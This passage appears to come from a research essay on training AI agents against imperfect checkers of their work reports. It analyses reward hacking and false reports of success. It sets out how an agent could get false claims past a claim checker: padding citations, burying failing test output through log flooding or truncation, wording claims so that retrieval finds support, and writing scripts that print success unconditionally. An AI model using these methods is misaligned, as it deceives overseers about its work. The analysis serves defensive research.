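*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a theory of why a policy can still learn when the checker makes errors. Let J be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is above zero, correct answers earn more on average, so the policy still learns and the errors mainly slow it down. When J is zero, the reward favours neither kind of answer. When J is below zero, wrong answers earn more on average and come to dominate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust the training signal to compensate for the rates at which the checker rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones.

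The reassuring experiments reversed rewards at random, but the errors checkers make on agents' reports are not random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, among equally correct answers, it is no more likely for one question or wording than for another. An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on what the answer contains. The rate of random errors stays fixed during training, but a policy can raise the rate of systematic errors by producing more of whatever triggers them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* itself notes that the errors of language-model judges are neither uniform nor independent.

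To compare random checker errors with systematic ones, Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can compute the correct answers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Then they built a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and otherwise reasoned much as before. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation program code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

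A checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed training. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. A stricter version accepted answers within the same distance, but only on one side. The stricter version made fewer errors but trained worse models, apparently because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

A claim checker's retrieval errors are systematic by this definition, because the retriever uses the claim's own words as its query. Suppose true claims pass 90% of the time and false ones 46%, so J is 0.44. If the policy adopts wordings that cut q from 0.6 to 0.2, false claims pass 82% of the time and J drops to 0.08. The theory treats J as a fixed property of the checker, but here the policy can change it.

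Some retrieval errors still behave like noise. With the same phrase, the checker may miss the evidence in one log and find it in the next, and these errors average out over thousands of tasks. Gupta and Joshi point out that the model in the arithmetic experiments did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A wording has to make the checker miss the evidence fairly reliably, across many different logs, before training can teach the model to use it consistently. Nobody has measured how many such wordings exist for agent reports.

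### How often the policy finds an opening

Training can only reinforce what the policy produces. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 answers from their untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell into any of the 14 worthless kinds. In control runs that started without planted examples, the policy did not exploit even the most vulnerable judge tested within 300 training steps. *HERALD* (2026) audits rewards for models that search for and cite sources, and its loophole detector similarly responded to only 18 of the 58,368 individual attempts sampled during training.

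Lyu and colleagues wanted exploitation they could study, so they planted the worthless answers in the data used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They then measured how often the starting policy produced each kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step, which they call its exposure.

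Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted answers, and in all 12 the kind with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only six. In five of the 12, the kind that took hold first was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. Predicting which kind will take hold therefore requires knowing how often the policy produces each kind, as well as how often the checker wrongly accepts it.

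This evidence weakens the third premise for exploits that are strange strings of characters, such as a lone bracket, but an agent can also get past a claim checker with an ordinary false report. If a policy wrote false reports at the 37% rate that Yang and colleagues found in everyday coding, and the checker accepted 46% of them, a training step with 256 reports would reward about 44 false ones.

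The 1.92 figure comes from one small model on mathematics problems, so it may not hold elsewhere. The 44 false reports would also contain many different mistakes and wordings, so each particular habit, such as describing a partial test run as a full one, would collect far fewer rewards. Still, this starting point is much more favourable to exploitation than 19 answers in 174,760.

### When training amplifies false reports

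A false report that earns a reward doesn't always become more common, because GRPO compares its reward with those of the rest of its group. Lyu and colleagues saw this in a run where exposure wrongly predicted that answers imitating a system message would become common. The judge accepted these answers 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the imitations had almost no advantage over the average answer and never spread.

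Comparing each answer's reward with the group's average also pushes the policy towards the exploits that are hardest to catch. Once one worthless answer makes up most of the group, the average reward approaches that answer's acceptance rate, and only an answer that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In six runs, a second kind of worthless answer took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first.

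Difficulty matters too. For a group of eight with acceptance rate a, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as

√( 7(1 − a) / 8a )

In the early steps, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems, which made each acceptance worth 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two-thirds of answers to easy problems, which made each acceptance worth 0.7 to 0.8. All the exploitation happened on hard problems. If the same holds for agents, false claims of success will spread mainly through tasks the policy seldom completes, where it also has the most failures to report.

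Experiments by Egashira and colleagues provide a more serious objection to the fourth premise. They repeated the keyword test with many three-token phrases and calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing it would have had under a perfect checker. A phrase that was common at the start and associated with bad answers caused collapse. A phrase associated with good answers produced a plateau, often even if it was rare at first. But a phrase that was rare and associated with bad answers faded during training and did no damage. Some exploits of a checker may fade without intervention in the same way.

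False claims in agent reports often come with a lot of real work, as in the cases that Yang and colleagues collected. If good repairs and overstated reports tend to occur together, training that rewards the repairs will also reinforce the overstatement. The result would look more like the plateau than the collapse, because the agents would keep getting useful work done while their reports stopped becoming more accurate.

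How much false reporting is present at the start can decide whether correctness falls at once, later or not at all, as it did in the simulation by Moya and colleagues. Their analysis shows what drives the change. Let w be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let G, H and N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. The share w grows if and only if

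(H − G) · (G − N) + w‖H − G‖² > 0

The first term measures a side effect of learning to be correct. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. For an agent, learning to write confident reports of success might have this effect. The term is negative if learning the task makes the exploit less likely relative to correct answers, as learning to repair code properly might. The second term is never negative, and it grows with w. When w is small, a negative first term can outweigh it, and accepted wrong answers become less likely relative to correct ones. When w is large, accepted wrong answers contribute enough to the update to make themselves more likely. The directions change as the model learns, so accepted wrong answers can decline early in a run and increase later.

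If a policy's reports were false 37% of the time, and the checker accepted every true report and 46% of the false ones, w would start at about 21%. In the simulation, correctness kept rising when w started at 10% and eventually fell when it started at 30%. The crossing point between these outcomes depends on the model and the task, so we can't tell from the simulation what an actual agent would do.

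### Training against seven flawed checkers

Most studies of exploitation estimate the true reward from samples or from a second, stronger judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which the true reward could be calculated exactly for every answer. The model received the rules of an access-control program, which allows or blocks an AI agent's tool calls, along with one call and the program's decision. It then wrote two to four sentences explaining the decision. Each call has ten features, such as the user's role, the authentication level and the destination of the data. These combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to work through all of them.

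The exact checker compares the features the explanation cites with the features that mattered. It finds every "minimal sufficient reason", a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any one of them is left out. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Recall is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation cites. The true reward is their F1 score, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

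Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this checker in seven ways. Before training anything, they audited each version on prepared explanations whose citations they had fixed in advance. Some cited exactly the right features, some cited half of them, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant ones. The audit produced two numbers:

- **Selection error:** the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.
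- **Signed gap:** the checker's score minus the true reward, on average. A checker with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

Selection error is directly related to the payment repair. For any h between 0 and 1, the false claim scores higher than the admission whenever the checker fails to refute the claim. The checker's selection error for these two reports is 0.46 when q is 0.6 and 0.82 when q is 0.2.

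After the audit, they trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps against each version. Before training, its true reward was 0.731 on 96 test cases from access-control programs that it never trained on. Where the table gives two final values, these come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Checker used in training | What it does | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward |
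|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Scores precision and recall | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Tests only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only that the decision is stated correctly | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Extraction noise | Misreads each feature's cited status 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
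| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to note the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

During training, the policy learned to exploit the sufficiency checker by padding its explanations with features that didn't matter. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, although only three mattered. An explanation that cites nearly every feature is bound to include the ones that determine the decision, so the checker scored it 1.00, while its true reward was 0.55. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but the explanations got shorter, so a developer watching only their length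 would have missed the padding. The policy also learned to pad under the recall-only checker.

The outcome-only checker failed differently because nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly. Whole groups therefore earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The policy's explanations got slightly worse while the checker's score stayed the same.

Noise in the checker weakened learning. When the checker misread 5% of features, the model still reached 0.821, but at 15% it finished below its starting point. This limits the claim that noisy rewards are tolerable, because each explanation involves ten features and misreading 15% of them corrupts the score of about 80% of explanations. The model was not exploiting the checker, though. The noisy checker's own score fell even further than the true reward, so a developer would have seen that something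 was wrong. Optimizer settings also mattered. An earlier run with the same noise but no limit on the size of each update collapsed to 0.083.

The remaining three checkers did little or no harm. They gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and the policy learns mostly from the ranking within each group. The checker with coarse categories was slightly optimistic, which suggests that optimism ruins training only when it comes with ranking errors that reward something the policy can do. The result for the language-model judge is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and that judge read a few sentences in full, whereas a claim checker has to find its evidence in a long log.

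Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact checker, in a formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which rewards within the group differ. The best-fitting β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic checker did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. The researchers suggest that a pessimistic checker wastes the training signal by mislabelling good behaviour, while an optimistic one gives the policy a bad behaviour to move towards. They fitted the formula after these runs had finished, so only new runs could test it.

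A claim checker that accepts whatever it can't refute is likely to score reports too high, because missing contradicting evidence can let a false claim pass but can't cause a true one to be rejected. A policy might also raise its score by padding a report with trivial true claims. The closest example comes from checkers of factual answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward called FactGRPO rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims in an answer. The reward included a relevance term, but the factual support term outweighed it. With fractional scoring, adding five trivial true claims, such as which files the agent opened, would raise the payment report's score from 0.8 to 0.9 even if the checker caught the false one. A perfect checker would also give 0.9, so this increase comes from the scoring rule rather than from checker errors.

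### What the replication changed

Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt their training program in different software and repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten comparisons with the exact checker, and in seven of them it exceeded two standard errors. The policies padded their explanations again, and the recall-only checker did even more damage than the sufficiency checker. Optimistic checkers were still worse than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking, with an estimated ratio of 3.2, but the uncertainty ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

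The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency checker reduced true reward by 0.218 in the original experiment, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new one. The formula predicted a reduction of 0.311 for the first new run, and the actual reduction was 0.084. Arunkumar and colleagues found that neither the number of trainable parameters nor the model's numerical precision explained the gap. They now claim only that the audit predicts which kind of failure to expect, and have withdrawn any claim about its size.

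A test on 14 public sets of real access rules, converted into the same form, also gave mixed results. The audit again classed the sufficiency checker as optimistic. Training on those rules taught the models very little because the task was too easy, and none of the checkers did damage distinguishable from zero. A model that had learned to pad on the artificial rules kept padding when tested on five of the real sets. It also got the highest F1 score of all the models compared, because citing almost every feature raised its recall to 0.965 and left its precision close to that of the untrained model. A developer who looks only at the total F1 score can therefore miss exploitation, even when the score is computed against the exact truth.

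None of these runs used a model with more than about 4 billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues tried one with 8 billion, but it didn't fit in their hardware's memory. Their evidence on whether a more capable policy would do more damage is mixed. Longer fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made Phi-3.5-mini better at the task, and the damage from the sufficiency checker rose from 0.017 to 0.087. The same change made no clear difference to Qwen3-4B.

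## Hiding a contradiction in a long log

A false claim can get past a claim checker if the log never contained the contradicting evidence, if the retriever doesn't return that evidence, or if the judge overlooks it.

An agent has some influence over what the log contains, because most of it is output from commands that the agent chose to run. It decides how often to run the tests, whether to list every test by name and how many files to print. Flooding leaves the contradicting evidence in the log but adds other output so that the retriever is less likely to return that evidence, or the judge is less likely to notice it.

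No published training run shows a policy learning to flood its log to get past a claim checker, so flooding remains a prediction based on how retrievers and judges work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest observed exploit, in which an agent in training learned to write messages that its judge couldn't handle.

### Evidence that never reached the log

The agent that reported "All clean" had cut a linter's output to one line, the opposite of flooding. It ran Biome, which checks code for errors and formatting faults, and kept only lines containing "Checked". The remaining line was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Yang and colleagues note that later validation found a formatting error, and that Biome can print this summary alongside error messages. The line therefore showed only that the check had run.

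A retriever would easily find the surviving line in this log, because it is short, it concerns the linter, and few other lines are similarly relevant. The judge would find nothing in it that contradicts the claim. A larger k or a stronger judge wouldn't help, because the filtered-out lines are not in the log. The only clue left is the filter in the command, much as the command that discarded error messages would still be visible in the CUDA example.

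Yang and colleagues found this case in ordinary use, not in training, and the agent may have filtered its output only to reduce the amount of text it had to read. But the case complicates the obvious defence against flooding, which is to penalise long logs. Under that penalty, the policy gets more reward for filtering its output, and some of what it filters out will be contradicting evidence.

### Competing for five places

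Suppose the retriever returns the five best passages (k = 5), and the failing test output ranks first for the claim "all tests pass". The agent then adds n passages to the log, and each independently has a 1% chance of outranking the failing output. The judge still receives that output as long as no more than four of the added passages outrank it, which has probability

Σ C(n, i) · 0.01ⁱ · 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to 4

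where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i passages out of n. If the failing output ranked fourth to begin with, there is room for only one more passage above it, and the sum stops at i = 1.

| Passages added | Still retrieved, if it ranked first | Still retrieved, if it ranked fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.7% | 74% |
| 250 | 89% | 29% |
| 500 | 44% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3% | under 0.1% |

The payment log has 2,000 passages, so an agent would have to add 1,000 more, making it 50% longer, to get the 3%. Suppose the judge reads the failing output correctly 90% of the time and the checker accepts any claim it can't refute. The false claim then passes about 10% of the time with 100 added passages, 60% with 500 and 97% with 1,000.

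Flooding would probably start with contradictions that the retriever already ranks low. When the failing output ranks first, the first hundred passages change the reward by less than half a percentage point, so a policy whose logs vary only a little in length gets almost no signal to write more. When the failing output ranks fourth, those hundred passages raise the false claim's chance of passing from 10% to 34%.

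The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%, though. Most of the text in a long log has nothing to do with the claim. Under BM25, a directory listing that shares no word with "all tests pass" scores zero, so it can't outrank any passage that does share one. Embedding search gives every passage some similarity score, but unrelated text seldom ranks near the top. If each added passage had a one in 10,000 chance of outranking the failing output, the agent could add 1,000 of them and the failing output would still be in the top five almost every time.

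Text that resembles the claim is far more effective. Suppose each added passage has an even chance of outranking the failing output. Ten such passages cut the chance of retrieving that output to 38%, and twenty cut it to 0.6%. That is lower than the chance with 1,000 passages that each have a 1% chance of outranking it. The agent can add such passages without inventing anything by rerunning a part of the suite that passes, since each run adds a passage about passing tests. A retriever that searched only the output of full test runs would exclude those passages.

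Real passages aren't independent either. Twenty reruns of the same tests print nearly the same text, so either almost all of them outrank the failing output or almost none do. If 1,000 identical passages shared a single 1% chance of outranking the failing output, it would stay in the judge's input 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, five copies would be enough to fill that input. Repeating one kind of output may therefore hide the failure or have almost no effect, and training would reinforce the kinds that hide it in most logs.

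Extra output can lower the judge's accuracy even when the failing output is still retrieved. The other four passages may all show passing tests, and a judge that can't determine which run came last might then treat the failures as outdated.

A language model can also do the selecting. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which provides software environments for agents that operate a computer, a judge first read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions and picked a few steps likely to contain evidence on each criterion. It then scored the run from screenshots of those steps and could ask for more. Its verdicts matched human annotators' on 95 of 120 tasks, whereas hard-coded checks of the software's final state matched on 113. The comparison doesn't show whether the judge did worse because of bad selection or bad judgement, but *OpenComputer* notes that the judge saw only a narrow window of the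 terminal and had to infer the rest.

### Logs longer than the judge's limit

Some judges read the log without a retriever. If the log exceeds a judge's length limit, the surrounding software truncates it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a judge with two truncation rules. One limited each tool result to 600 characters, and the other removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, 12,000 characters is about 3,000 tokens, or less than 1% of the payment log.

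Under rules like these, the content of the added text doesn't matter. Suppose the checker keeps only the first 500 and last 500 passages of a log. Failing test output that appears after the first 500 passages survives only if fewer than 500 passages follow it, so an agent can always remove it by printing 500 passages of any text after the last test run. With ranked retrieval, the same amount of unrelated text would have almost no effect.

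A length limit on each tool result can hide a failure with even less text. Test runners usually print their summary last. If the checker keeps only the first 600 characters of each result, a run that lists all 212 tests by name pushes "3 failed, 209 passed" past the limit. The agent can produce that list just by turning on the runner's verbose option. If the checker keeps the last 600 characters instead, it keeps the summary but may lose the names of the failing tests.

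Cutting can also remove evidence in the agent's favour. Im's experiments included gates, safeguards that review the evidence before an agent changes any data. The gates read a shortened digest of the conversation. In the episodes that Im traced, the digest had dropped details such as the order's status and the customer's authentication, and the gates rejected valid requests. A longer log therefore helps a false report if the checker accepts claims that nothing contradicts, but it can get a true one rejected if the checker requires support for each claim. In the second case, the policy has a reason to keep its output short or to put the supporting output where the checker won't cut it.

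Truncation did not explain the judge's worst errors in this study. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a retailer. Human annotators confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup, and giving it the full transcript made no difference. But these agents had no incentive to lengthen their transcripts, so the result doesn't show that truncation would be harmless in training.

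### Evidence in front of the judge

Im's judge passed the forbidden changes even when given the whole conversation. A stronger judge still passed six of the 11. It caught all of them when it was also given the policy document, but then it also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 without calling a model. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the log recorded one, but it needed the benchmark's answer key for the first part. The judges graded whole episodes instead of checking claims, but the study shows that a judge can overlook decisive evidence even without flooding.

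Extra length may make this worse, at least for small judges like the one in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, which was less accurate on longer texts. But that judge only had to pick the better of two responses, which is a different task from finding one failed test among hundreds of passing ones.

Asking a judge to consider everything at once may be a mistake. Froger and colleagues compared two verifiers on 450 agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. The first was a language model that received all of the agent's actions and all of the criteria in a single prompt. It was right about 53% of the runs it accepted. The second used the same model but matched the agent's actions to the required ones one by one, and used ordinary code to check exact details, such as which email the agent had replied to. It was right about 99% of the runs it accepted. The verifiers differed in several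 ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much prompt length contributed to the gap.

### The code that overwhelmed a judge

Froger and colleagues also used their structured verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit the verifier's first version. In Gaia2, agents operate a simulated smartphone with email, chats, a calendar and other apps. For each task, a human annotator listed the changes a correct run must make. The verifier requires an exact match for details such as identifiers. For free text, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the annotator's.

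In search tasks, the verifier checks only the message in which the agent gives the user its answer. During training, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most events scheduled. Its message began like an answer, then turned into a long string of nested template conditions and counters, and contained no usable answer. The judge passed it, and Froger and colleagues write that such messages "overwhelmed" the judge. They added a check on the message's style, identical for every task, and found that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

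This is good evidence for one part of the flooding argument. A policy in training learned, apparently by trial and error, to write hard-to-judge text, which earned more reward than its content deserved. It learned this without needing the information that a language model was reading its messages.

The Gaia2 experiments are weaker evidence that a policy would bury a failed test in a long log. The judge saw the correct answer beside the agent's message, so it didn't have to search for anything, and the agent had nothing to hide. The code was in the message being judged, which corresponds to the report rather than the log. The judge may also have accepted the code because it imitated a calculation of the answer, regardless of its length. Short, convincing code and a thousand pages of test output could fool a judge for quite different reasons, and the experiments did not try to separate them.

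A style check is also easier to apply to a message than to a log. Template code doesn't belong in an answer to someone asking about their calendar, so the check can reject it without knowing the correct answer. But a coding agent's log is supposed to contain code, long listings and repeated test runs. Rejecting all of these would penalize careful debugging, while allowing them would probably let a policy fill the log with them to hide a contradiction.

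### Why longer runs were easier to judge

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) provides the best evidence against the worry about length. In the study, language models judged about 1,300 runs by agents that operated websites and desktop software. The judges saw each run in full, as a sequence of screenshots and actions. They tended to be too generous, but they were generally better at catching failures in longer runs. The table gives the results on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, averaged over three judging models.

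| Steps in the run | Runs that succeeded | Verdicts that were correct | Failed runs that the judges caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 54% | 71% | 41% |
| 11–20 | 20% | 59% | 49% |
| 21–30 | 16% | 67% | 63% |
| More than 30 | 2% | 89% | 89% |

On VisualWebArena, a set of website tasks, the share of failures caught also rose, from 40% in runs of up to five steps to 65% in runs of more than 20. Overall accuracy there fell from 68% to 61%, then rose to 65%.

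Andrade and colleagues explain the trend mainly by what long runs looked like, and don't conclude that length itself helps a judge. An agent that needed more than 30 steps had usually lost its way, for example by opening irrelevant applications over and over or by deleting files. Nearly all of these runs failed, and the failures were easy to see. The judges seem to have done worse on the few long runs that succeeded, recognising 67% of them compared with 97% of the short successes, but the 67% is based on only about nine verdicts.

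So the rows of the table contain different kinds of failure. To learn what flooding does, a researcher would have to compare the verdicts on the same failure with and without extra text around it. The agent in the payment example has done competent work rather than getting lost, but three tests still fail, and another 500 passages of output won't make those failures easier to see.

Training on the judge's verdicts could also reverse the trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten long failures are obvious and the judge catches 95% of them, while the tenth is tidy work with a buried failure, which the judge catches 30% of the time. The judge then catches 88.5% of long failures, about the same as in the table. Training makes the failures that the judge catches rarer. Once the two kinds are equally common, the same judge catches only 62.5% of long failures. The agents that Andrade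 and colleagues studied had not trained against these judges, so their long runs were long because the agents were struggling. A policy trained against a checker might also have long runs because longer runs had earned more reward.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged website runs in the same study, it caught 63% of the failures of two weaker agents, but only 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. This suggests that more capable agents fail in ways that are harder to spot. Andrade and colleagues warn that strong agents on long tasks might make judges even more generous, and say that current benchmarks make this hard to test. None of these agents had learned from the judge's mistakes, but Yang and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

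The first row of the table may matter more to a developer than the last, because the judges missed 59% of the failures even in runs of ten steps or fewer. Some of these misses come from how the judge works. When Andrade and colleagues had the model describe how such a task is normally done before it saw the run, the share of failures caught rose from 41% to 61% in the shortest runs and from 49% to 70% in runs of 11 to 20 steps. As long as a checker misses most failures in short logs, a policy gains little by flooding the log. The incentive grows as the checker improves, because burying a failure then gives the policy a larger advantage over leaving it in plain view.

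## Wording claims and writing log text so that support is found

The retriever in a claim checker searches the log using the words of the agent's claim, so the agent writes the query. The agent also writes much of the log, including its notes, its commands and the files it creates. It can therefore influence both the query and the text being searched, unlike someone searching the web, who writes only the query.

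Flooding the log helps a false claim pass only if the checker accepts whatever it can't refute. But a false claim can also pass a checker that requires support if the retriever returns a passage that seems to support it. No published training run shows a policy learning to get false claims past a checker of agent logs this way. Researchers have observed parts of the process separately, in retrievers, in judges and in a simulator trained with reinforcement learning.

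### How wording decides which passages return

Suppose the agent in the payment example ran the full test suite and got "212 passed". It then tidied the code and ran the suite again, which gave "3 failed, 209 passed". The log also contains the agent's note "now I'll make sure all tests pass".

BM25 becomes simple if every passage has average length and contains each word at most once. A passage's score is then the sum of the IDF values of the words it shares with the claim. A common formula for IDF is

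IDF = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Let N be 2,000, and suppose that "212" occurs in 3 passages, "failed" in 40, "passed" in 60, "pass" in 80, "3" in 200, "tests" in 300 and "all" in 500. The table gives the scores for three possible claims.

| Passage | "All tests pass" | "212 tests passed" | "3 tests failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
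| Note: "now I'll make sure all tests pass" | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| First run: "212 passed" | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Final run: "3 failed, 209 passed" | 0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The claim "all tests pass" matches neither run, and the agent's note only states an intention, so a checker that requires support should reject the claim. "212 tests passed" retrieves the first run, which confirms it almost word for word. The final run shares only the word "passed" with it, as do 58 other passages, so the final run probably wouldn't rank in the top four. If reports that give a number score higher than reports that say "all tests pass", training makes numbers more common.

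A vague claim is easier to support because more passages are consistent with it. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent reported an entity list with "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch because "infinite scroll" has a definite meaning. Had the agent reported that the list "can load further items", the claim would have been consistent with the button.

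The agent can also narrow a claim to the part that succeeded, such as "the refund tests pass". Accurate reports often need this kind of narrowing. In another of the sessions, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the test with the mock client and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". A claim checker would pass the report just as easily if the agent left out that caveat.

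Even a perfect checker would accept a vague or narrow claim, such as "the refund tests pass", if it is accurate. Using such claims is therefore not exploitation if the true reward measures only accuracy, although the reader learns less from them. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages omission. They propose scoring an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work to see whether the reporting score distinguishes them.

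### Passages that resemble a claim without supporting it

A retriever ranks passages by similarity, but the judge needs passages that support the claim. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested whether embedding models could find a passage with the same meaning as a query when other passages had more similar wording. They used 500 queries and a collection of 117,088 competition mathematics problems. Each query had one true match, the same problem in different words, and decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. With the heaviest rewording, neither of two current embedding models ranked the true match first for any query. One model ranked it in the top ten for 55.4% of queries and the other for 21.0%. In one case, the top-ranked decoy differed from the query only in a flipped inequality sign. Its cosine similarity to the query was 0.860, while the true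 match came fourth with 0.821.

They also tested records of agents doing household tasks in a simulated home. A result counted as correct if it recorded the same kind of task, such as heating something and putting it away, with a different object and container. Three embedding models ranked a correct result first for 6.8% to 11.0% of queries, compared with 14.1% expected from random choice. The models were apparently matching records by object names.

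Training retrievers to recognise meaning doesn't fully remove this tendency. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pairs of texts with similar words but different meanings still received inflated similarity scores after such training. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that, conversely, similarity understates the relevance of a document that answers a question without repeating anything in it.

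Literal matching sometimes helps the checker find contradictions, because a contradiction may be a near-copy of the claim with one detail changed. If the final run had printed "not all tests pass", that line would have ranked near the top for the claim "all tests pass".

It doesn't help with outdated evidence, because neither BM25 nor embedding similarity considers when something happened. The first test run in the payment log passed, and its output matches "212 tests passed" exactly. But a reader of the final report would assume the claim is about the finished code, and that run tested an earlier version. A judge that receives only the first run's output can't detect that the agent edited the code afterwards.

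Agents make this mistake without being trained to. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues categorised, 12 credited real work or results to the wrong version of something. In one case, the agent pushed a fix to a branch and told the user that an existing pull request contained it, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A search of that log would find the fix, the push and the pull request, all of them real. Whether training against a checker would make such claims more common is an open question.

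Checkers that search the web already filter out evidence newer than the claim. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained a model to check claims through web searches and removed every page published after the claim. For a claim about finished work, a log checker would have to remove older results instead. It would also have to decide which edits matter, since a change to the refund code makes a test result outdated but a change to the changelog doesn't.

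### Short passages, early positions and exact names

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested how features of a passage affect the score it gets from embedding retrievers. They compared scores for pairs of Wikipedia passages that differed in a single respect, over 250 queries. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that used exactly the same form of a name as the query, repeated the name, were short, or put the relevant sentence first.

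The researchers then tested these preferences together by pairing a passage that repeated the name from the query but didn't contain the answer with one that contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The eight retrievers preferred the passage with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

Like the first passage, an agent's progress note is short, opens with its subject, and uses the same everyday words as a claim. Test output is more like the second, since the summary usually comes after pages of diagnostics. The note may therefore have an advantage in retrieval even if the agent wrote it only to keep track of its work.

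The size of that advantage in real logs is uncertain. Fayyaz and colleagues made the final comparison as hard as possible, and Wikipedia text is very different from terminal output. Cutting a log into short passages also limits how deeply a summary line can be buried. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, gives some idea of how much document layout matters. Keyword search beat embedding search on its documents, which averaged 13,376 tokens and had their evidence spread out. Embedding search did better on an earlier benchmark, where the first 512 tokens of a relevant document were enough to find the answer for 86.5% of queries.

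Neural retrievers may also favour text written by language models over human-written passages with the same meaning. Several studies found this preference, but they disagree about its cause. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) connects it to low perplexity, which means that the text is easy for a language model to predict. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) attributes it to fine-tuning instead, because the retrievers it tested scored the more predictable passage higher no more often than chance.

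The preference may not carry over to logs, because these studies compared two pieces of prose with the same content, and a test runner's output is a different kind of text. If it did carry over, an agent's own messages would outrank program output on the same subject.

### Success messages that no test produced

Suppose the agent writes a script that runs the tests and then prints "All 212 tests passed" without checking the test runner's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The script prints the message even when tests fail. Programmers write scripts like this by accident. The message appears in the log as tool output, although the agent wrote it.

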